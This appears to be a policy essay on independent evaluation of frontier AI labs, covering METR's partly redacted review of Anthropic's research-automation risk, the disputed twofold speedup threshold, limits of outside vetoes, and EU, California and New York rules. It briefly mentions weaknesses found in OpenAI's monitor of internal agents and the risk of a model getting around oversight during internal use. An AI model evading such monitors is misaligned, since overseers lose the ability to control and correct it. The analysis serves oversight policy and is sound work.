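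Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reports that the stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

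The company also controlled part of the agenda. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capability research, before METR had reached a conclusion. Proposals for a joint slowdown would depend on outsiders being able to check that division. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined.

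### A disputed threshold

An approval point needs a trigger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the trigger that Anthropic's policy sets for the automation of research. It requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the speedup be plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

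In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said that AI had produced a significant speedup, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

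METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

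The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, and it is too small to detect with a confidence interval that runs from 1.5 to 2.8. When the evidence is this imprecise, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company acts only once someone shows that the speedup has reached two, it can carry on for a long time. Applying "silence means no" to the threshold would require the company to act unless it could show that the speedup was below two, so it would have had to act in August.

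### What METR's earlier review changed

In May 2026, METR criticised the evidence behind Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the model.

METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dangerously before reaching that point.

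METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported that conclusion. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. An evaluator with a veto would have had a difficult decision, since the company's argument was inadequate but its conclusion was probably right. A reviewer of research plans should refuse in that situation and ask for better evidence, because the same reasoning may lead to a wrong conclusion about the next model. METR could only publish its criticism, and by then the model was already in use. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

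By autumn, METR had much better evidence, including benchmark scores, computing records and its own interviews, and no longer had to rely on a staff survey. But the public could see less of this evidence because, in this case at least, closer access brought more secrets into the analysis, which gave the company more to remove.

Anthropic's formal power over what METR published also varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto its publication or redact any part of it, and drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

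### Informing a decision or stopping one

METR's reviews can inform a decision, but their published terms don't give METR the power to stop one. They also arrive late. The review of the July 15 models appeared 113 days after that date. If Anthropic really was improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

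Information can still lead to a refusal if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a subpoena to let Congress see the full METR report. Congress could read the redacted evidence without publishing it, which would partly answer Anthropic's objection that disclosure could help competitors.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls for as much of the evidence as possible to be public. She argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify, so outside evaluators should investigate the main questions themselves, as scientists would, and show their data. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, and readers could tell tough evaluators from friendly ones. The November redactions show the limit of this approach, since the details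 readers need to check a conclusion about how AI speeds up research could also help competitors achieve the same speedup.

Even with a veto, outsiders couldn't keep up with ordinary research plans. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks have about 1,100 hours. If they did nothing else and spent half an hour on each plan, they could read 2,200 plans, which is 11 days' worth at 200 plans a day. An outside veto is realistic only for a handful of decisions a year, such as starting a very large training run or letting a new model do research inside the company. For those, the evaluator would need to be involved before the decision, with an agreed deadline and a rule for what happens if the review isn't finished by then.

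### What companies have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The company also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

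The declared aim is for the evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. That would give them valuable information, but it doesn't create a point at which their approval is required. METR's experience in the same weeks also shows that an evaluator can have a desk in the building and still be unable to tell the public what it saw.

Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal agents as of July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. An evaluator with the power to refuse could have made the agents wait until someone had checked the fixes.

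### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal definition of real review. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

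It would do little for research plans even then. Designing AI experiments isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. Those rules apply to the risks of the model as a whole, and a company can follow them without having a person approve each experiment.

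California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what happens inside the company. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must explain how they review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it extensively themselves, and how they handle the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

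The decision to use a new model extensively inside the company is a good point to require approval, because it comes before the model writes thousands of research plans. But the company writes its own framework and makes the decision itself. The state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows the California law in most respects. Under both laws, the reporting deadline starts only after a serious safety incident, but New York gives developers 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

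None of these three laws requires a person to approve a research plan before the work begins. A company that let its agents start 200 experiments a day without anyone reading the plans would probably comply with all three, unless it had promised human review in its own published framework.
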